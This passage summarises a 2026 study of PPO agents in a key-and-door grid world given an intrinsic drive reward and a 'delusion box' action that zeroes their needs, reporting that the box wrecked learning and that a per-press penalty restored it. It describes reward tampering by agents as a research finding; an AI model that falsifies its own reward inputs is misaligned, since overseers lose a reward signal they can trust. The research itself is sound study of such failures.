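In Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, the agents are much simpler, and the best possible policy is known. They move through a small grid, where they have to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They receive up to 1 for reaching it, and less the longer they take. They also have three "needs", to explore, to grasp things and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows slowly until the agent satisfies it. The sum of their squares is the drive D, and at every step the agent receives an extra reward of

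Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

When these rewards are summed, the intermediate drive values cancel, so the total over an episode is the initial drive minus the final drive. This total cannot exceed 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

In some runs, one of the seven actions sets all the needs to zero. This action is a delusion box because it falsifies the quantities from which the program computes the reward, though the reward it can give is limited. An agent that maximised its reward would take this action once or twice and still go to the goal. In all 200 sampled layouts, that plan yielded at least 1.46 in discounted reward, while any plan that never reached the goal yielded at most 0.75.

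Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. They learned the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they learned in 0 of 20 runs with it and 20 of 20 without it. The choices of the agents that failed stayed close to random among the seven actions, rather than settling on the reset action. These agents earned a reward of about 0.7 per episode, less than half of what the best plan would have earned.

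Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that an agent acting at random takes the reset action about once in seven steps, so it already collects nearly all of the 0.75. He thinks these frequent small reliefs then mask the occasional reward for reaching the goal. All but one of the 80 agents with the reset action reached the goal at some point in training, but nearly all of them failed to learn from it.

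This box ruined the training without producing a policy that pursued reward effectively. An analysis of what an optimal agent would do, like Ring and Orseau's, would have suggested that the box was almost harmless. Metoyer varied little in the training method, so it is unknown whether other settings would have avoided the failure. He also calculated the value of the best plans only after the experiments.

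Penalizing each press of the reset action led agents to solve the task again. In one configuration, 1 of 20 agents solved it with no penalty, 3 did with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 did with a penalty of 0.1. With the 0.1 penalty, 7 agents still pressed reset at least once per episode on average.
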